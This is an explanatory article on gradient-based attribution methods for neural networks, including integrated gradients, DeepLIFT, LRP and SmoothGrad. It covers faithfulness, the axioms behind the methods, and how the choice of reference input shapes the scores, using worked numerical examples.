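# Gradient-based attributions for neural networks: faithfulness, stability and the choice of reference input

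## What an attribution claims and when it is faithful

A neural network that classifies images is a function that takes a list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and returns a score for each possible class. A gradient-based attribution explains one prediction after the fact, using the function's derivatives to score each input number for its part in the result. Researchers do the same with networks that process text, medical records, DNA sequences and loan applications. A feature is any unit of the input that receives a score, such as a pixel, a column of a table, or a token (a word or a piece of one). An attribution is the list of all the feature scores for one prediction.

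An attribution explains a single number, the network's output. For a classifier, this is usually either the logit, which is the raw score the last layer computes for a class, or the probability, which is the exponential of that logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The probability of a class rises when the logits of other classes fall, even if its own logit does not change. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they searched for images that maximise the score of a class.

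The gradient of the output is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues motivated its use as an attribution with a linear model, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and that function's weights are the gradient. One backward pass computes all the slopes. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept each pixel's largest absolute slope across the colour channels and displayed the result as an image.

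Such pictures are called heat maps or saliency maps, and drawing them involves further choices. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual scheme, in which red marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that lower it. The article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots absolute values instead, so a pixel that counted against the class looks the same as one that counted for it. It also caps the scores at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate the colours.

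### The slope question and the contribution question

People use attributions to answer two questions. The slope question is how the output would change if a feature changed slightly from its present value. The contribution question is how much of the output is due to the feature having its present value rather than some other value.

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to separate the slope question from the contribution question. Capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in x₂ adds far more to the final capital. But if the investor put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, x₁ supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ only $10,000. The ranking is reversed, and both rankings are correct. They call methods for the slope question "local" and methods for the contribution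 question "global". These terms can be confusing because other authors, including Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call any explanation of a single prediction local.

The contribution question can be answered only relative to a point of comparison. In the investment example, that point is an investor who put in nothing. For a network, it is the reference input, which stands for "nothing there" and which many papers call the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that a reference is needed because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition they suggest an all-black image, on which the network's score is close to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important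 Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. The attribution scores can change a good deal depending on the reference chosen.

In a linear model the two questions are close relatives, because slope times distance from the reference gives the contribution exactly. Networks bend, and then this breaks down. Sundararajan and colleagues show it with a network of one feature,

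f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Below x = 1 the function is simply f(x) = x, with slope 1. From x = 1 onwards the ReLU term is 0 and f stays at 1. Take 0 as the reference and 2 as the input. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and since x is the only feature, x must account for all of the rise. But the slope at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 still gives 0.

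This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tracks the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as an image changes step by step from the reference to a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes, so the gradient at the photograph is measured where the output is nearly flat. Integrated gradients is meant to address this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line between reference and input.

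Switching features off one at a time, without using gradients, can also fail. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs, i₁ and i₂, whose output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At i₁ = i₂ = 1, the gradient is zero for both inputs. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough by itself. Setting both to 0 lowers the output, but doesn't determine how to divide the drop between them.

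Confusing the two questions leads people to misread scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) warn in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive score from a method that uses a reference does not necessarily mean that raising the feature will raise the output. In the one-feature network, for example, x has a contribution of 1 at x = 2, but raising x to 3 does not change the output. Nor does a zero score necessarily mean that the output does not depend on the feature. They cite a clinical-trial analysis in which Shapley values (another way of dividing an output among features) close to zero were taken as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

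### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be wrong even when the question it addresses is well posed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier papers often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will act on it as though it described the model, which may be worse than having no explanation.

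A heat map can look sensible without showing what the network relies on. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of each image's top left corner encodes the digit. A network trained on these images scores above 99%. The article compares two heat maps. The first, from an edge detector with some blurring, traces the digit and would look more convincing to someone judging by eye, but it uses no information from the network. The second, from a gradient-based method, highlights the corner. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

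Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the "right" evidence also fail, because they record what a model ought to use rather than what it does use. The argument is sound for ordinary models, but someone who rigs the data, as with the digits, does know part of what the model uses.

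They are just as wary of measuring whether explanations help people at a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The explanations would be useful, because users would trust the nicer-looking ones and make better decisions, but they would be unfaithful, because the highlighted words had nothing to do with the prediction.

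Faithfulness is a legal requirement in US consumer credit. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues explain that, under the official interpretation of the rules, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is meant partly to deter discrimination, which an innocuous but false reason would conceal, and partly to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in score among the factors. This method addresses the contribution question. An applicant who wants to know which modest change would help is asking something closer to the slope question, and saturation can make the two answers differ.

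### Faithful to which claim

"Accurately reflects the model" cannot be measured until it is defined more precisely. Shanklin and colleagues trace the problem to the attribution, which does not specify how its scores should be interpreted. A reader may take the scores as forecasts of how the output will change when features change, or only as a ranking, or may look at just the top few features and treat them as the ones that matter. Even the last reading is ambiguous, since it could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are sufficient for it.

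In the saturated network with two inputs, these readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation. Suppose an explanation of the output at i₁ = i₂ = 1 names only i₁. The output stays at 1 when only i₁ is kept, so i₁ suffices. But it also stays at 1 when i₁ is deleted, so the prediction does not depend on i₁. The explanation is therefore perfect on one reading and worthless on the other, even though what the network computes is not in dispute.

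Published measures conflict in the same way. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three such measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete, not because of measurement error or disagreement over what faithfulness is. Whoever evaluates an explanation has to complete the requirement by saying which claim matters for the intended use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise lists several inequivalent ways of putting faithfulness into practice. Shanklin and colleagues' account is persuasive for tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, but its formal framework does not cover tests that retrain the model.

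An earlier diagnosis came from Jacovi and Goldberg, who found three assumptions beneath the existing tests, none of which they necessarily endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model gives similar outputs to similar inputs only if its reasoning on them is similar.
- The parts of an input contribute independently of one another.

The two-input network violates the assumption of independence. The assumption about similar inputs connects faithfulness to stability, which is how little an attribution changes when the input or the model changes slightly, but neither guarantees the other. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, note that an explanation with the same scores for every input is perfectly stable but uninformative. A faithful attribution can also be unstable. In the one-feature network,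 the slope is 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01, so an attribution that correctly reports the slope has to jump between those points.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and finding one shows little. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

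### Why there is no answer key

Attributions have no known labels to check them against, as a classifier's predictions do. When a heat map highlights the background of a photograph, the network may be using the background, or it may be using the object and the attribution method may be wrong. If the attribution does poorly on a faithfulness test, the test itself may be flawed.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients gave weight to pixels of the leaf. The leaf may well have contributed to the prediction, since butterflies of this kind sit on leaves. Yet one standard test, which measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, would count those pixels as errors.

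Another test is to alter the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the network's output drops. But the altered picture may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the output could drop for that reason whether or not those pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have.

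*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the observed effects of a given set of interventions within some tolerance, and the model must have been trained on, or explicitly regularised for, the altered inputs those interventions produce. This standard is demanding enough to rule out deletion tests on an image classifier trained only on whole photographs. Some attribution methods also rely on inputs unlike the training data. Integrated gradients, for example, evaluates the network on blends of the reference and the photograph, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges are outside the training distribution.

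### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" has at least three meanings in the original papers. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for an axiom, which requires a feature to receive a non-zero score if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and give different outputs. The plain gradient violates this axiom on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Yeh and colleagues use the word for instability. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution, max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all inputs y within a small distance r of x, where Φ(x) is the attribution at x. Bilodeau and colleagues use it in the statistical sense, for the probability that a person who relies on the attribution detects some behaviour of the model when the model has it, in the worst case over all such models. High sensitivity is therefore desirable in Bilodeau's sense but undesirable in Yeh's. Ancona and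 colleagues add "Sensitivity-n", which holds when the scores of any n features add up to the change in output from removing those n features together.

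## How gradient-based attributions are computed

Every gradient-based method starts with the backward pass, which uses the chain rule to compute the slope of the network's output with respect to each input feature. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of the operations along each path from the feature to the output, then adds up the products. Methods differ in where they evaluate the slopes, what they multiply them by, and whether they alter the slopes of individual operations. In the formulas that follow, F is the output being explained, x is the input with features x₁ to xₙ, x′ is the reference input, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of F with respect to feature i.

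### Methods that use slopes at or near the input

The plain gradient gives feature i the score

∂F/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x.

The gradient measures the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel and needs no reference input. Simonyan and colleagues interpret the pixels with the largest absolute slopes as the ones that have to change least to move the class score most. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, they used the highest-scoring pixels in their heat maps as starting points for a program that separates an object from its background by colour. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on class labels, without boxes drawn around objects. The gradient therefore carries information about where objects are, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because a network can also rely on the background.

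Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Multiplying each input value by its gradient gives, for a linear model, that input's contribution to the output relative to a reference of zero. For images, this also produces sharper heat maps than the gradient alone, though Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the heat map even if the gradients contain none. And if black is coded as 0, black pixels always score 0, so the heat map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

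When a function is curved, the products of gradient and input generally don't sum to its output. Take f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient is (3, 2), so gradient times input gives 2·3 = 6 for x₁ and 3·2 = 6 for x₂, a total of 12. Each 6 is correct for one feature by itself, since setting either feature to 0 reduces the output from 6 to 0, but the total counts that same 6 twice.

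SmoothGrad deals with a different problem, the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for it. The network might really use pixels scattered over the image, or the slopes might fluctuate so sharply at small scales that their value at any one point means little. To look into the second possibility, they moved from a photograph to a copy with so little added noise that people could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly. They therefore proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

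(1/n) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ),

where each εₖ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well for their image classifier, and going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference.

SmoothGrad estimates how the output changes with the feature on average in the neighbourhood of x. It does not fix saturation, because the average is still close to zero if the output is flat throughout the neighbourhood. The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They acknowledge that the sharpening may have causes other than the one they propose. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that the noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, so SmoothGrad's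 average includes slopes from images that cannot exist. It attributes up to 12.62% of the noise to this source.

Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. When the ordinary gradient travels backward, a signal R gets through a ReLU unit only if the unit's forward input z was positive. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, lets R through only if R itself is positive. Guided backpropagation imposes both conditions, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in their review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*:

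- ordinary gradient: pass R if z > 0;
- deconvolutional network: pass R if R > 0;
- guided backpropagation: pass R if z > 0 and R > 0.

The signal that reaches the input is no longer the slope of the network's function, so it cannot be interpreted exactly as either a slope or a contribution. Wang and colleagues note that the method cannot identify features that lower the output, because the rule discards negative signals. Smilkov and colleagues found that the method produced the sharpest maps of those they compared, but often failed on images with uniform backgrounds. It also seemed the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same image.

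Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. It works at the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose output is a stack of K small grids A₁ to A_K, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight ωₖ, the average of ∂F/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid, and then combines the grids:

ReLU(Σₖ ωₖ · Aₖ).

A position scores highly if it contains patterns that raise the class score. The method resembles gradient times input, but it is applied near the network's output and uses averaged gradients. The grid of positions is much coarser than the image. The final ReLU removes regions that lower the class score.

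### Methods that pass scores back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the value of the output, which it calls relevance, and hands this back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If unit i supplies zᵢⱼ (its activation times the connecting weight) and unit j receives zⱼ in total, including its constant bias term, then unit i receives the share

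zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

of unit j's relevance. The small number ε prevents division by zero and gives this version its name, ε-LRP.

Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the slope of every activation function f is replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, this ratio is the same as the slope, 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP is therefore identical to gradient times input on a network whose only activation functions are ReLUs. With a sigmoid, f(0) is 1/2, so the ratio becomes enormous near z = 0. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrated its scores on a few features and produced nothing meaningful.

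DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, brings in a reference. It runs the network on the reference input and records what each unit receives there, z̄. In its standard form, the Rescale rule, the slope of each activation function gives way to

(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄),

the average slope between the reference and the input. The final score multiplies the modified gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This gets past saturation. In the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with input 2 and reference 0, the ReLU receives −1 at the input and 1 at the reference, and its output is 0 and 1 respectively. The ratio is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2, and the score is 2 · 1/2 = 1, the full rise in the output. Gradient times input and ε-LRP both give 0.

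DeepLIFT's attributions can fail to sum to the change in output when a network multiplies signals together, as the gates of LSTM networks do. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). The output is 3 at (2, 3) and 0 at the reference (0, 0), but their formula for DeepLIFT gives 3 to each feature, a total of 6. In their other tests, DeepLIFT's scores behaved very much like those of integrated gradients and were faster to compute.

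### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) uses the slopes of the whole network, unmodified:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along the straight line from the reference to the input, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value between those two points. Their product, the score, is one measure of how much the feature contributed to the output.

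Completeness, the property that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), follows in three steps. Let φ(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output a fraction t of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

φ′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)).

The integral of φ′ from 0 to 1 is φ(1) − φ(0) = F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

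For f = x₁·x₂, the straight line from the reference (0, 0) to the input (2, 3) consists of the points (2t, 3t), with t running from 0 to 1. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3t on this line and averages 1.5, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 2 · 1.5 = 3. The partial derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 2t and averages 1, so x₂ gets a score of 3 · 1 = 3. The two scores add up to the output of 6, whereas the gradient-times-input scores add up to 12.

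The derivation needs care for ReLU networks, which have kinks where no slope exists. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that these assumptions are not enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 rather than 1. They prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The output must never change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved, which rules out the staircase, and F must have slopes at almost every point on the line of integration. The function max(x₁, x₂) meets the first condition but fails the second on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two features are always equal, so IG is undefined there.

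### The sum used in practice, and completeness as a check

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps. The version in the original paper is

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)).

With 20 steps, the slopes in x₁ for the product example are 3/20, 6/20, ..., 3. Their average is 1.575, which gives x₁ a score of 3.15 instead of 3. x₂ also scores 3.15, so the total is 6.30 for an output of 6, an error of 5%. The scores are too high because the sum uses the slope at the end of each step, and the slopes increase along the line. With 300 steps, each score is 3.01. Using the slope at the middle of each step would give exactly 3 in this example for any number of steps.

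Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they advise users to compare the sum of the scores with this difference and to increase m if the two don't match.

A mismatch shows that the sum has not converged or that the code has a mistake. A match is weaker evidence, because errors in different features can cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), the exact scores are 1 and −1, but a single step gives 2 and −2. Both pairs add up to 0, the true difference in output, so the check passes even though each score is off by 100%. It is safer to also double m and see whether the individual scores change. Both checks test only the arithmetic, not whether the reference was sensible.

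### The axioms and the methods that break them

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by a list of axioms:

- Sensitivity (a): a feature that alone accounts for a change in the output gets a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity (b), also called dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on at all gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different they are inside.
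- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal scores.

Implementation invariance matters because training can produce different weights for the same function, and an explanation should not depend on which weights it produced. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved an impossibility theorem whose premises include completeness and the seemingly harmless property of linearity.

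One small network is enough to separate several of the methods. Sundararajan and colleagues write the same function in two ways:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two always agree, since both are 0 whenever x₁ is below 1. At (3, 1) the output is 1. With reference (0, 0), IG gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both versions. A hand calculation with the Rescale rule gives DeepLIFT scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance because average slopes, unlike true slopes, do not obey the chain rule. Guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero at every input, because the signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is always negative. Yet raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the zero score breaks sensitivity (a).

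Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP also breaks implementation invariance, but whether it does depends on the propagation rule. On a ReLU network, ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes and is therefore invariant. Because of the same equivalence, ε-LRP fails sensitivity (a), which they say LRP satisfies. On the saturated one-feature network, it gives the feature an attribution of 0.

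| Method | Sensitivity (a) | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | breaks | holds | breaks |
| Gradient times input | breaks | holds | breaks |
| Guided backpropagation | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| ε-LRP | can break if the network has biases | holds on ReLU networks, not in general | holds without biases if f(0) = 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | holds unless signals multiply | breaks | holds unless signals multiply |
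| Integrated gradients | holds | holds | holds |

The entry for guided backpropagation under implementation invariance comes from the following example. The function −x can be implemented as a single weight of −1 or as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). At x = 1, guided backpropagation gives −1 for the first implementation and 0 for the second.

### Is integrated gradients the only method that fits?

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the axioms lead to IG alone. Their argument rests on two claims, both of which turned out to be false as stated. The first is that only path methods, which add up gradients along any route from the reference to the input, straight or not, satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. The second is that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

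The claim about path methods came from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several parties make demands on a joint project, and a rule divides the total cost among them. Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that rules with the corresponding properties are averages of path methods whose paths are monotone, meaning that no feature's value reverses direction between the reference and the input. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, observe that his theorem relies on costs never falling as demand rises, which ensures that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Friedman also assumed that the cost function is smooth and that the reference is zero demand.

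Once negative scores are possible, attributions along paths that turn back also satisfy the axioms. For example, a path for x₁·x₂ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1) could make one full anticlockwise lap of the unit square before going right and then up to the input. This path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2, which add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires. But raising x₁ never lowers the product anywhere in the square, so no average of attributions along monotone paths could give x₁ a negative score.

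Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their reference values towards their input values. With this axiom, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) on smooth models are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. They prove this by adding a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, applying Friedman's theorem, and then subtracting the linear function's scores. The result extends to ReLU networks wherever the scores exist and the paths do not run along the kinks. They left open whether, without the extra axiom, every method that satisfies the other axioms must be an average of path methods of some kind.

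They also correct the claim that completeness implies sensitivity (a) for every method. The implication holds for IG because a feature that does not differ from the reference always scores zero, so the one feature that differs receives the whole difference in output. It can fail for other path methods, where a feature that changes along the path and returns to its starting value can receive a nonzero score.

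Lerma and Lucas point out that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the reference and equal values in the input. In that case, a monotone path must keep the two features equal throughout. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom by using a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lerma and Lucas construct such a method, but admit that it is artificial and no reason to abandon straight lines. A less artificial example is *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which argues that its path preserves symmetry even though the path is curved and depends on the model.

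*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A suitable change of units turns any reference into (0, …, 0) and any input that differs from it in every feature into (1, …, 1). In these units, all features have equal values at both ends, so symmetry requires them to stay equal along the path, which makes it a straight line. The path remains straight when the units are changed back. IG is therefore the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

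Their other results single out IG among attribution methods in general, without assuming a path at the start:

- One uses linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality says that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, each score is proportional to the feature's value.
- Another uses completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity. If one model's slope in feature i is nowhere greater than another model's slope in feature j, then feature i's score per unit of change may not be greater than feature j's. A feature at its reference value scores zero.
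- The last begins with products of powers. For x₁ᵃ·x₂ᵇ with reference zero, the scores must divide the output in the ratio a to b. A continuity condition then extends this from polynomials to smooth functions in general.

These theorems are sound, but they depend on added axioms, some of which are easier to accept than others. Proportionality makes sense for investors who pool their money. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a model's features, which are rarely amounts of the same thing. They doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and recommend IG where its more distinctive axioms suit the application.

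### What the axioms leave open

Shapley values, which also come from cost sharing, satisfy every axiom on the original list but differ from IG attributions. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched from its reference value to its input value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with Shapley values on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x₁ is the smaller feature, so the output equals x₁, and IG gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can switch from their reference values to their input values. In either order, the output stays at 0 until both features have switched, so the second one gets the whole 1. Averaged over the two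 orders, each feature gets 1/2.

IG credits the bottleneck, while the Shapley values reflect that neither feature has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but they also raise practical objections to Shapley values. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, which can be switched in 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The half-switched images may also be out-of-distribution. These objections concern computation and data, which the axioms don't cover.

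Other examples can lead to the opposite intuition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with both features at 2 and a reference of zero. IG gives x₁ a hundred times the score of x₂, in proportion to how many times each appears as a factor. The Shapley values are equal, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find naive. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so someone who wants to know which features are necessary for the result may prefer the equal scores.

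The axioms also don't determine the reference, because every theorem assumes that one has already been chosen. For f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), IG gives 3 and 3 with reference (0, 0), 2 and 3 with reference (1, 1), and 0 and 6 with reference (2, 0). All three attributions satisfy completeness and the other axioms. Averaging IG over a set of references, as expected gradients does, preserves a version of completeness, but the user still has to choose the set.

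The axioms also cannot determine whether a user should ask the contribution question or the slope question. Sensitivity (a) and completeness presuppose the contribution question because they compare the input with a reference. The plain gradient does not satisfy them, but this is not a defect for someone asking the slope question. At (2, 3) the slopes are 3 and 2, so a person who can change only one feature slightly and wants the largest gain should choose x₁, even though IG gives x₁ a score of 0 when the reference is (2, 0).

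## How the scores change with the reference input

A linear model shows the effect of the reference most simply, because it has no curves or saturation to complicate matters. In the model F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, integrated gradients gives feature i the score

wᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and the input is (5, 1), so that the output is 8. Three references give three different attributions:

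| Reference | Output at the reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| (4, −1) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

With the reference (0, 0), x₁ has the higher score. With (4, −1), x₂ does, although the model and the input are the same. Both rankings are correct because they answer different contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than a particular other thing. The first row explains why the output is 8 rather than 0, and most of that difference comes from x₁ being 5 rather than 0. The second row explains why the output is 8 rather than 1. Here x₁ is only slightly above its reference value, and x₂ accounts for most of the difference.

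Even the sign of a score depends on the reference. In the third row, x₁ gets a negative score because its value of 5 is below the reference value of 6, although the model's output always rises with x₁.

In a linear model, changing the reference shifts a feature's score by the same amount for every input, so it doesn't affect comparisons between two inputs. In a network, the average slope between the reference and the input can change as well. For example, in the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving the reference from 0 to 1 lowers the score at x = 2 from 1 to 0.

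### Why a feature at its reference value scores zero

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's averaged gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any feature that has the same value in the input and the reference gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, shows that integrated gradients can give an important feature a score of 0 when its value equals the reference. In one example, a model that predicts health risks has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, a reference of all zeros still gives blood sugar a score of 0. Similarly, in a photograph of a killer whale, a black reference gives the black parts of the whale no score, even if the network recognises the whale by them. A white reference would give the white parts no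 score instead.

Sundararajan and colleagues intended features at their reference values to score zero, since the reference stands for absence and an absent feature should get no credit. This is a problem when the reference value also carries information for the model. In the medical example, the reference is a patient with a fatal blood sugar level. A model that has learned the danger should predict a high risk for that reference, and the scores explain only how the real patient's risk differs from it.

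### What output the reference should produce

Checking the output at the reference would catch the medical mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference at which the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output and readers can ignore the reference. This check would not help in the killer whale example, because the output for that class is already near zero on a black image.

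"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a reference input that gives a near-zero output and contains no signal. The first condition is not enough because someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the reference, the attribution for an elephant picture could contain traces of the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, and the paper's only reason for choosing black is that it may give cleaner edges in the heat map.

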